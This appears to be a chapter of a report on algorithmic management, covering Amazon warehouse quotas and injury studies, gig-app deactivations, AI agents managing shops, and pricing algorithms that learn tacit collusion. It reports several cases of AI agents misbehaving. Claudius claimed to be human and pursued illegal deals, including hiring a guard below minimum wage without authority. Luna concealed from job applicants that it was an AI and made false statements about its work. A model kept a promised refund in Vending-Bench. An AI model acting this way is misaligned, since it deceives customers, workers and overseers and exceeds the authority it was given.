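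The rules are stricter for machine-learning systems that perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Their manufacturers must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. An example would be a camera system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot arm when they come close. If a learning program only chooses the arm's speed, and a conventional safety system enforces the limits, the manufacturer can usually certify the machine without outside help. Keeping AI out of the safety functions, as the Yokkaichi plant did, also reduces paperwork. It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a model that learned before the sale and has not changed since.

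The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover any changes in the machine's behaviour that the manufacturer can foresee. The machine may not go beyond its defined task and movement space, however much it learns, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, and these records must remain available for a year so authorities can check them.

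Responsibility can pass from a machine's manufacturer to the factory that buys it. If a factory installs new software that lets a robot arm move faster than its manufacturer planned, and the arm now needs an extra guard, this is a substantial modification under the regulation. The factory then takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine, including certification. If the arm instead learns by itself to move faster, nobody has modified it, so the original manufacturer has to explain why the limits it set allowed this. It can do so even if, like the maker of Matthias's lift, it could not have predicted the particular movement.

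## Warehouses and delivery apps that set the pace of work

The European rules for learning machines limit how a robot arm may move around people, but far fewer rules limit software that sets how fast people must work. Such software is part of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, pace, monitor, reward or discipline work. The best-documented case is Amazon's American warehouses, which have more than 740,000 workers in over 1,000 buildings.

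Much of the evidence comes from the Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024). Staff of the committee's chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders, interviewed 135 workers and obtained 285 documents from Amazon. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business lobby, objected that the report relies mainly on individual workers' accounts. These workers chose to come forward, so their accounts may not show how common some practices are. But the injury rates come from Amazon's own filings, and Amazon employees carried out the internal studies.

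### How software directs a shift

In a warehouse with robots, a picker stands at a station while the robots bring her tall containers of goods, often one straight after another. She doesn't choose her tasks or when they arrive. A screen shows her which item to take, and she finds it, scans it and puts it in a bin.

Each scan also records the time, which lets the software measure a worker's pace. Her rate is the number of items she handles in an hour. Workers reported expected rates of up to 450 for picking and 600 for sealing envelopes by machine, or one envelope every six seconds. Takt time is the average gap between scans. "Unknown idle time" is time when she is inactive without a reason Amazon accepts.

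One worker had to keep his takt time, the average time per scan, at 13 seconds or less over the whole shift, including toilet visits and machine faults. That meant about 2,490 scans in nine working hours. If he lost half an hour, he had to scan every 12.3 seconds for the rest of the day to catch up.

Each week Amazon compares workers with others doing the same job in the same building, and the slowest 5 per cent may receive a warning. Repeated warnings lead to dismissal, though Amazon says this is very rare. Automated systems start the process and managers deliver the warnings. Workers can also receive separate warnings for idle time. One worker attributed 48 idle minutes to several trips to the toilet. The manager accepted 14 of those minutes and issued a written warning for the other 34.

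A ranking can put more pressure on workers than the "fixed quotas" Amazon says it does not have. If 100 pickers all work a tenth faster, the slowest five are no safer. In 2020, Amazon flagged the slowest workers only if they also worked at half the expected rate or less, and it is unclear whether that condition still applies. Pickers cannot protect themselves by hiding capacity, as Soviet factory directors could, because the scanner records every item.

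### Speed as the objective, injury as a constraint

The rankings do not account for strain or injury. A picker who saves two seconds by twisting her back instead of moving her feet improves her score that day, and the pain may not start for months. Her managers have similar incentives, because a dashboard compares each building's output with company goals and they must explain any shortfall to their superiors.

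Amazon did consider injuries in separate studies. In August 2020, analysts on an internal study called Project Soteria looked for policies that would "maximize rates/productivity" while keeping the likelihood of injury below a threshold. They treated speed as the objective and injury as a constraint, much as the bakery's program minimised waste as long as shops did not run out of bread too often.

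The analysts calculated that pickers could handle 341 items an hour instead of 282 without raising the injury rate, provided that Amazon made several other changes, including full staffing and an increase of more than 600 per cent in unpaid time off. The committee found no sign that Amazon adopted the plan. The plan also treated the current injury rate as acceptable by using it as the limit.

### What the injury rates can show

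American employers must record work injuries that need more than first aid, and many file these records with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator. To compare companies of different sizes, analysts calculate the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. A warehouse with 65 injuries in two million hours has a rate of 6.5.

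| Group, 2023 | Recorded injuries per 100 full-time workers |
|---|---|
| Amazon warehouses | 6.54 |
| All warehouses with at least 1,000 employees | 5.4 |
| All warehouses | 4.8 |

The last two groups include Amazon. When the committee's staff removed it from the industry figures, Amazon's rate was nearly double that of the remaining warehouses every year from 2017 to 2023.

Amazon replied that large warehouses are the right benchmark because its buildings in this comparison average 1,400 employees. The Senate staff called this misleading because only 168 of the 419 buildings have more than 1,000 employees. But if the average covers all 419, well over half of the employees must work in those 168, so the comparison is more reasonable than it seems from the number of buildings. A bigger flaw is that Amazon employs nearly 80 per cent of all workers in American warehouses of that size, so the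 benchmark largely reflects Amazon's own warehouses. Even so, Amazon's rate is higher than the benchmark.

Amazon also pointed to its courier operations, which had 6.3 injuries per 100 workers against an industry average of 9.7, but this is not evidence about its warehouses. The company's claim of improvement in its warehouses is accurate, but the size of the improvement depends on the starting year. The warehouse injury rate fell by 27 per cent from 2019 to 2023, but 2019 was unusually bad, and the 2023 rate was only about 10 per cent below the 2017 rate.

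A Senate committee suspected that Amazon's first-aid clinics kept some injuries out of the records by delaying referrals to doctors. A company spokesperson told Axios that there was "zero truth" to the claim of systematic under-reporting (*Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges*, 2024).

Even perfect records would not show that the pace of work causes the difference, because Amazon's warehouses may also differ from others in their goods, shift lengths or share of new employees. To separate these causes, researchers need to compare similar people working at different speeds, or the same people before and after a change in pace.

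### Two Amazon teams disagree

Project Soteria began after Amazon paused warnings for slow work and allowed unlimited unpaid time off in March 2020, early in the pandemic, and injuries fell sharply. Its analysts examined 42 possible factors in injuries, using data on about 423,000 employees over 28 weeks. In some buildings, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first warning about speed. Each additional 15 hours of flexible time off was associated with a 15 per cent lower likelihood of a reported injury.

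The team recommended keeping the pause and testing more time off. Senior leaders refused and asked for ideas that would not reduce productivity or delay deliveries. Amazon resumed the warnings that October for the slowest 3 per cent, but later raised this to 5 per cent again.

Amazon calls the Soteria paper "analytically unsound" and says the injury data from 2019 and 2020 are outdated and distorted by the pandemic. The objection about the pandemic is serious because orders, staffing and workers' willingness to report small injuries may all have changed in the same weeks. A worker may also get a warning because pain has already slowed her down, in which case the warning did not cause the injury.

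In 2022 the Soteria team proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new container reached a picker or stower. Amazon asked a second internal team, Core AI, to check Soteria's analysis, and Core AI reached the opposite conclusion. It found that people who handled 250 items an hour had little more than half the injury rate of people who handled 100, and suggested that slower workers might be frailer.

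Core AI acknowledged in its report that it could not follow individuals over time, so it could not rule out another explanation, that people slowed down because they were hurt. One worker in Pennsylvania told the committee that he picked 212 items an hour before a shoulder injury and 55 afterwards. Core AI also had no data on expected rates, so it could not test whether a high target makes people rush.

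Amazon could have settled much of this by adding the gap at randomly chosen stations and comparing injuries. Soteria's proposed trial would at least have come closer to an answer than either team's analysis of old data, but Amazon dropped it after Core AI recommended against it. The company is right that Soteria did not prove that speed causes injuries, but this defence is weaker because the trial might have shown whether speed does.

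An earlier pilot in a Washington warehouse moved pickers to another job for at least a quarter of their shift. Strains and similar injuries fell by half. Picking slowed at first from 300 to 260 items an hour, but by the end of the pilot it was faster than before. The result is encouraging, but the pilot covered only one building for about three months.

*Performance Pay and Workplace Injury* (2015), a peer-reviewed study by the economists Benjamin Artz and John Heywood, found that American blue-collar workers were more likely to be injured when their pay depended on output. The study followed workers over several years and compared each with themselves, so lasting differences in frailty cannot explain the result. But it examined pay rather than rankings and warnings, so it does not show how much those affect injuries at Amazon.

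### A limit of 1,940 picks

A second study, Project Elderwand, proposed in 2021 that pickers handle at most 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 an hour after breaks, to avoid too much strain on their lower backs. Pickers averaged 2,398 and exceeded 3,000 at some buildings.

The study estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of strains and similar injuries by 19.1 per cent. But 1,940 is also 19.1 per cent less than 2,398, so the estimate appears to assume that risk falls in proportion to the number of picks. The study also found that every additional 100 picks raised injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 per cent. At that rate, the limit would reduce risk by only about 3 to 4 per cent. The limit may still be sensible, but the 19.1 per cent estimate is weak evidence for it.

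The Elderwand team wanted the software that assigns work to limit injury risk by pausing assignments and requiring a break when someone was working too fast. Amazon tried an early version and dropped the idea. ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns* says the company called the method "ineffective", and an Amazon witness testified that the software could not enforce the limit. That problem is a reason to improve the software or lower the expected rate, and it does not show that 3,000 picks a day are safe.

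### Amazon's record in safety cases

Washington State came closest to getting a legal ruling against the pace itself. Its inspectors found that 10 of 12 processes they examined at a warehouse in Kent created a serious risk of injury, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Amazon cited for unsafe work practices at Kent fulfillment center* (2022). The department proposed a $60,000 fine and suggested remedies that included setting the pace of each process based on an analysis of ergonomic risk. In another case, the department said workers at a delivery station in Sumner had too little time to lift packages properly, The Columbian reported.

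Amazon appealed four such citations, and a judge cancelled them in July 2024 after a year-long hearing. Amazon said the state had too little evidence that the pace was hazardous, Insurance Journal reported. The state appeals board confirmed the decision that October. It ruled that Amazon had not put workers at increased risk, according to The Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024). The state planned to take the case to court. Unlike the Senate staff, the judge heard both sides present evidence at length, so the ruling is a setback for the claim that Amazon's pace is unlawful.

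Federal inspectors also cited Amazon over strain injuries at its warehouses. In December 2024 the Department of Labor settled these cases, which involved ten sites, for $145,000 and Amazon's promise of safety measures across the company. OSHA has since extended its programme of warehouse inspections by five years, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (2026). But OSHA's maximum fine for a serious violation was just over $16,000 in 2024, too little to change how a company of Amazon's size sets its targets.

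### Laws against hidden quotas

Several states have tried to regulate the targets directly. California's law took effect in 2022 and New York's in 2023, and Minnesota and Washington passed similar laws. According to the department's *Another Amazon fulfillment center cited for unsafe conditions*, Washington's law requires large warehouses to disclose their quotas. The quotas must leave time for breaks, using the toilet and fetching safety equipment.

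These laws do not set a safe number of lifts. A picker may learn that her quota is 350 items an hour, well above Elderwand's limit, and still have no right to a lower one if the quota leaves time for breaks. In June 2024 California fined Amazon nearly $6 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon contested the fine, saying it had no fixed quotas.

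Workers have used the New York rules too. Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes how union members at one warehouse won a state investigation. The investigation gives them a forum in Bovens's sense, since officials can demand answers from the company and impose consequences. But fines and investigations show only that officials are enforcing the laws. To find out whether the laws prevent injuries, researchers would have to compare injury trends at similar warehouses in states with and without them.

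A federal bill would have banned dangerous speed quotas and required companies to disclose their other quotas, according to Senator Edward Markey's office (2024). Congress did not pass it before the session ended.

### How apps assign jobs, pay and penalties

Unlike warehouse workers, many people who deliver food or drive passengers have no employer or wage. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the European Union work through apps. Simet and Bacciarelli work at Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for stronger rules.

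When a customer orders a meal, a delivery app estimates which nearby courier could bring it soonest and offers them the job at a set price. The courier has a short time to accept. Depending on the company, refusals, lateness and customer ratings can affect later offers or lead the app to close the courier's account, which companies call deactivation. The courier seldom knows how much each of these counts.

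In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system for booking shifts discriminated against riders who were ill or on strike. The highest-ranked riders could book the next week's shifts at eleven on Monday morning, while others had to wait until three or five in the afternoon, when the best shifts had often gone. Riders lost points if they missed a booked shift or cancelled late, whatever the reason. The designers had not programmed the system to punish strikers, but they had chosen to ignore why a rider was absent.

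Payment by the job also rewards speed. A courier who earns €4 per delivery makes €12 an hour if each one takes 20 minutes and €16 if each takes 15. In *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (2021), the economist Cody Cook and colleagues studied more than a million American Uber drivers. Men earned about 7 per cent more an hour than women under the same pay formula, and roughly half of the gap arose because men drove faster. The formula therefore paid people for speed, though the study did not measure crashes.

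Drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. Working fast does not guarantee a decent income. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses.

Nearly a third of the platform workers in a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas said that an algorithm had deactivated them. Companies later cleared nearly half of these workers of wrongdoing. If the answers are accurate, about one respondent in seven lost access to work over something they had not done. The survey may have attracted people with complaints, so the share of all app workers who were wrongly deactivated could be lower.

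In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and its competitor Ola to give drivers more information about automated decisions that affected them. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

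### What a worker can demand from a human reviewer

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which governments had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, is meant to spare workers from fighting such cases one at a time. It presumes that people are employees if the app company controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that companies wrongly treat one in five platform workers as self-employed. Those workers can miss out on the minimum wage and sick pay.

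Only four of the 27 EU member states met the deadline to implement a law protecting delivery workers, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The four are Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the start of December.

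The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) lists rights to information, to human review of important decisions and to contest them. For a courier whose account the company wants to suspend, the directive requires the following:

1. A person must make the decision to suspend or close the account. Software may recommend it.
2. The company must give written reasons no later than the day the suspension starts. The courier can also discuss them with a contact person who has the training and authority to explain the decision.
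3. If the courier asks for a review, the company must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks.
4. If the decision violated the courier's rights, the company must correct it, or pay compensation if it no longer can.

Human review could still become a formality, as it did at Uber and as the experiments on people who approve AI recommendations suggest. To prevent this, the directive requires enough trained staff with the power to overrule the software, and it protects them from punishment for using that power. Regulators could check whether these rules work by counting how often reviewers reverse a suspension. If hardly any appeals succeed at a company whose software makes as many mistakes as the Texas survey suggests, its reviewers are probably just approving what the software recommends.

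The directive also bars companies from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on employed platform workers or endanger their health. This comes closer than the American quota laws to requiring that the software not injure workers, although courts will have to decide how much pressure is undue. The rule does not cover ordinary warehouse staff, because they do not work through a platform.

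Couriers in the other 23 countries generally cannot enforce the new rights against a private company until their parliaments act. Until then, they can use the EU's data protection law, as the drivers in the Amsterdam case did. That law lets people contest important decisions that a machine made alone, but a courier may first have to prove that no person was meaningfully involved.

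## Shops managed by AI agents

In three small businesses that opened in or after 2025, an AI agent chose the stock, set prices and made many of the rules. Two of the businesses have employees whom the agent hired. Delivery apps also manage workers with software, but when an app suspends a courier, it applies rules that people at the company wrote.

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, has helped to run all three. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), such businesses are meant to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm. The company therefore has a reason to publish its failures, though odd failures are also good publicity. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the company's San Francisco shop except marketing.

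### Project Vend, from losses to profit

The first business was a small shop in the San Francisco lunchroom of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran it in early 2025. Claudius could search the web, email suppliers, keep notes, change prices and message customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shelves. One of the researchers told TIME they were trying to understand what "the autonomous economy" would look like.

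The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800 in about a month. Claudius sold tungsten cubes at a loss and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It did not accept a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It also claimed for a while to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London. But the researchers had changed many things within a few months:

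- Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced the original model.
- Claudius received a customer database, a web browser, reminders and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. It could also collect payment before ordering.
- New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request.
- A second agent, "Seymour Cash", acted as chief executive and set sales targets.
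- A third agent, "Clothius", designed and ordered T-shirts, hats and other branded goods.

The customers, who were Anthropic's staff, also behaved differently because they grew tired of haggling. Anthropic does not report keeping any machine on the old arrangement while the others changed, so nobody can work out how much of the profit came from each change.

Anthropic's researchers think the compulsory checks were among the most effective changes. Prices went up and promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. The researchers doubt that the chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. Some nights it and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence"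 until morning. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

The profit also depended on people. Claudius could not pay suppliers and had to ask a human before each purchase, and Andon Labs' staff still delivered goods and filled shelves. Anthropic does not say whether the profit figures include the cost of that labour, which an ordinary shop would have to pay.

Claudius also pursued deals that would have broken the law. An engineer asked it to agree in advance on a price for onions to be delivered in January. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts for onions. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius began negotiating to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. In each case somebody who happened to know the rules stepped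 in. The shop had no procedure for checking whether a deal was legal, and a business whose customers knew less about the law might have gone ahead.

### A simulated year of sales

Andon Labs also tests models on Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine by itself. In the second version, the agent starts with $500 and spends a simulated year finding suppliers by email, negotiating with them and setting prices. Its score is the money it has at the end. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would earn more than $60,000.

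These scores allow a cleaner comparison than Project Vend does, because every model gets the same tools and market. But the score measures only money, so dishonesty lowers it only if it loses sales. Opus 4.6 told one simulated customer that a refund was coming and then kept the money. The simulation also has no lease or staff, which turned out to be two of the harder parts of running a real shop.

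### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in Cow Hollow, a wealthy part of San Francisco. According to SFist (2026), the company signed a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna a corporate card, and told it to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. The founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, said they did not expect the shop to make much money. At the opening, Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

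Andon Labs let the agent, Luna, choose what kind of business to run. Luna picked the concept, found the stock, set the prices and commissioned a mural, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. It chose to sell books, candles, art prints, games and branded goods. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* lists some of Luna's mistakes. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the remaining 999 up for sale. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because of a drop-down menu of locations. It could not draw its logo consistently, so the moon face on the wall differs from the ones on the merchandise.

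Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when asked. It explained that saying so in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". This is a plausible business reason, but it is also a reason to tell applicants, because those who would be deterred have an interest in knowing.

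SFist reports that the shop was ready for opening day but Luna had scheduled no staff, while The Next Web says Luna lost the rota a day later and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in.

Luna can also watch the shop through security cameras. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, lists surveillance of employees and false statements by Luna about what it had done in the shop. An AI system wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence of how serious either problem was. The false statements still matter for judging how independent Luna is, because some descriptions of its powers come from Luna.

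In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and took problems such as broken tools to "the Board", meaning people at Andon Labs. It told Sherwood News that the board had to approve large purchases and changes to opening hours or policy. If this is accurate, Luna makes routine decisions alone, such as those about candles, and only makes recommendations on anything that would be hard to reverse. This division is sensible, but logs of both kinds of decision would be better evidence than the agent's own description.

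In June, two doctors from a Boston hospital tried to buy mugs from the shop. Shoppers order by picking up a blue telephone and talking to Luna, which was offline that day. The employee in the shop could not take cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised it. The doctors then spent about two weeks exchanging emails with Luna over failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken. Andon Labs had given an agent the right to make decisions without giving anyone a way to act when it stopped working.

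By August the shop's balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,200, according to Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Some of that money presumably went on setting up the shop, so later months may cost less, but the balance would have to fall much more slowly to last the three-year lease.

Petersson blamed the losses on lenient management and a lack of business intuition. The lack of intuition is the more convincing explanation. Luna's best-known act of leniency was tolerating an employee who was late to 17 shifts. Even if the shop had stayed shut for an hour each time, it would have had to lose almost $2,300 an hour to explain the missing $38,800. An employee who spoke to Pirate Wires (2026) was also more worried by Luna's failure to run the shop profitably than by its treatment of the staff.

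### The café in Stockholm

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini. Mona had a budget of about $21,000 and instructions to make a profit and be friendly. It arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It also advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the job offer, according to Fortune (2026).

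Mona did much worse at the sort of routine ordering that the bakery's software handled. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* on an order of 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and named it the "Hall of Shame".

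Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs attributed the repeated orders to the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Once an old order drops out of the window, the agent has to look it up to find that it already bought gloves. That would explain the repeated orders, but not why the agent bought eggs for a café that cannot cook them.

By May the café had taken in about $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Andon Labs hoped that setup costs explained the gap, which was reasonable for a new café, but later sales make that explanation seem less likely. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found in November that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days the fee for running the model matched or exceeded revenue, even before the cost of coffee, rent and wages. Early sales had come to roughly $200 a day, which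 ten customers buying coffee and a sandwich would be unlikely to spend. The café probably lost many of its first customers when it stopped being news.

### How Luna came to recommend a dismissal

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that, as far as it knew, an AI boss had fired a human employee for the first time. TIME ran its report under a similar headline, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026). According to the logs that Andon Labs described, the firing was a longer process in which people intervened several times.

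1. Six days before hiring the employee, Luna wrote a staff handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness could lead to dismissal.
2. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory. The employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed, which summarised a report by the technology site The Decoder.
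3. Other problems followed. Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then changed its answer, but the employee bought the snacks anyway. On another occasion it wrote "STOP" to the employee, who was about to leave the shop unattended.
4. Andon Labs' staff told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and then to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit", as quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026).
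5. Luna found the handbook and proposed a warning.
6. A staff member pointed out that the employee had already had several formal talks, including a written warning. Luna then went through the whole record and recommended dismissal. It also offered an alternative, a final written warning with two weeks to improve.
7. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation, agreed with it and told the employee. Luna had advised that this should happen in a conversation.

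TechFeed describes the warning in the fifth step as a spoken caution, while Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes it as a formal warning. Either way, the proposal shows that Luna had lost track not only of its handbook but also of the steps it had already taken against the employee.

The reports also disagree about which model ran Luna. The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6, but The Star and TechFeed name the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Andon Labs had probably upgraded Luna after the opening. Stronger models than either have since come out, so these lapses are poor evidence of what an agent would do today.

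Luna and Mona had both been lenient before this case. Andon Labs had reported that they approved all 26 requests for time off and gave no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. Luna also approved shifts on seven consecutive days, which can require extra pay under California law. Lenient treatment is pleasant for the person who receives it, but colleagues may have to cover the missing hours, and an employee who has heard no objection for weeks has little reason to expect a dismissal.

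Some workers told reporters that having an AI boss was "nauseating" and "disgusting", according to Ynet. But the employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called it the easiest job he had ever had and his manager "a damn near non-entity". He was not troubled by the dismissal of his colleague, who he said had been unreliable.

### The same case with other models

Andon Labs replayed the case three times with each of seven models. Four models recommended dismissal every time, and more capable models generally did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, was an exception and never recommended it. After a reader guessed that the older GPT-4o would not fire anyone, Andon Labs tested that model too, and it chose dismissal in 20 per cent of its runs.

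The replays are weak evidence for Petersson's worry that developers are training models to be "more ruthless" in pursuing goals. They cover a single case in which the written policy allowed dismissal and the employee had broken it many times, so a recommendation to dismiss may only mean that a model was applying the policy carefully. A better test of ruthlessness would use an employee who was late because of a sick child, or one whose dismissal would save money but break the policy. Petersson himself said the experiment did not show that an AI boss is harsher, since a human manager would have fired this employee much sooner.

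The replays also start from a situation that people had already identified as a problem. They can show how a model answers when someone raises the question of dismissal, but Luna's main failure was that it never raised the question itself in all those weeks.

Andon Labs ran similar replays of Luna's search for a replacement. The candidate had missed the first interview and had changed jobs often, and Luna counted the job changes as broad experience.

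| Stage of the hiring decision | Result in 21 replays |
|---|---|
| After the application | All 21 recommended hiring |
| After a reminder of how the dismissed employee had behaved | 18 wanted to check references first |
| After nobody could reach a reference and the candidate had worked a paid trial shift | 17 recommended hiring |

Andon Labs finally required at least one successful reference check. Luna could not get one, so the candidate did not get the job.

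In both decisions, the agent's recommendation shifted toward the latest human comment. The agent recommended dismissal after a hint that the employee might be a poor fit, and asked for references after a reminder of past trouble. These comments also contained relevant facts, so changing the recommendation was not necessarily a mistake. Andon Labs could separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the facts by giving models the same record with different questions. If "Is this employee the right fit?" leads to dismissal and "How could we help this employee improve?" leads to a training plan, the person who words the question has a large influence on the decision.

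### Who decided?

Petersson describes these businesses as having no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune. Andon Labs says it intervenes only if an agent does something illegal or unethical. Under that rule, Luna's decision would take effect unless someone objected.

In the dismissal, however, Andon Labs intervened because Luna was doing nothing, which was neither illegal nor clearly unethical. Its staff raised the question, corrected Luna's first answer and approved the second. There is no sign that Luna would have acted without their prompts. The staff could have dismissed the employee without Luna's recommendation, and they thought a human manager would have done so earlier. Luna therefore only advised on this decision, even though it ordered stock by itself.

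Luna's part was still more than a formality. Luna assembled the reasons from months of records and proposed a milder alternative, and the replays show that a model could have answered no. But the people who reviewed the recommendation had asked the question that led to it, so their review was not an independent check. An independent reviewer might have asked why an employee should lose a job over a rule that the manager had ignored for weeks.

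Andon Labs legally employs all the workers, guarantees their pay and would have to answer a claim for unpaid wages or unfair treatment. It says it chose this arrangement so that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgement alone. Workers therefore have someone to complain to, but the company also runs the experiment and publishes most of what outsiders know about it.

The headlines about Luna credited or blamed a machine for something people had steered, which reverses Elish's moral crumple zone. Andon Labs was open about its role, writing that Luna "needed a nudge". An ordinary employer might be less open. A manager who wanted to get rid of someone could ask an agent a leading question and present the answer to the employee as an impartial assessment. To contest it, the employee would need to see the manager's questions as well as the agent's recommendation.

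## Experiments in which algorithms coordinate with each other

Luna and Mona each set prices for a single shop. When two competing shops both use pricing software, each shop's best price depends on what the other's program does next. Economists call it collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level by punishing anyone who cuts them, and tacit collusion when the sellers never discuss it. In experiments, programs have reached such prices without being instructed to and without exchanging messages.

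### How a table of numbers learns to price

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers. Each product costs $1 to make, and both sellers choose a price at the same moment in every period. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 is:

e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

The two prices are p₁ and p₂. A cheaper product attracts more buyers but not all of them, and the 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. With 100 customers, the formula gives these profits per period:

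| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| Seller 1 cuts to $1.66, seller 2 stays at $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

At $1.47, neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both products would charge $1.92. Two separate sellers would also like to charge $1.92, but each is tempted to undercut the other.

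Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a Q-learning program, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices the sellers could have charged last period and a column for every price it could charge now. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of long-run profit, and after each period the program updates the cell it has just used:

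new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit now + δ × best value in the next row)

The learning rate α, 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how much one new result counts, and the discount factor δ, 0.95, sets how much the future counts. Suppose the cell for undercutting a rival holds 600. The program undercuts and earns $41, but the rival responds with a low price, and the best value in the next row is only 560. The new value is 0.85 × 600 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 560), or about 596. The program therefore lowers its estimate of the value of undercutting, even though the period was unusually profitable.

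At first the programs choose prices at random, then do so less and less often. After 500,000 periods, about one choice in seven is still random.

The researchers measured the outcome by the profit gain, Δ:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 under competitive pricing and 1 under perfect collusion, so an average profit of $28 would give 0.5. The programs reached 0.85 in the main experiment and between 0.7 and 0.9 with other settings for learning and random choice. Adding competitors reduced the profit gain to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four, still above the competitive level.

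### The response to a price cut

High prices alone do not prove collusion, because the programs might not have learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and observed how the other responded.

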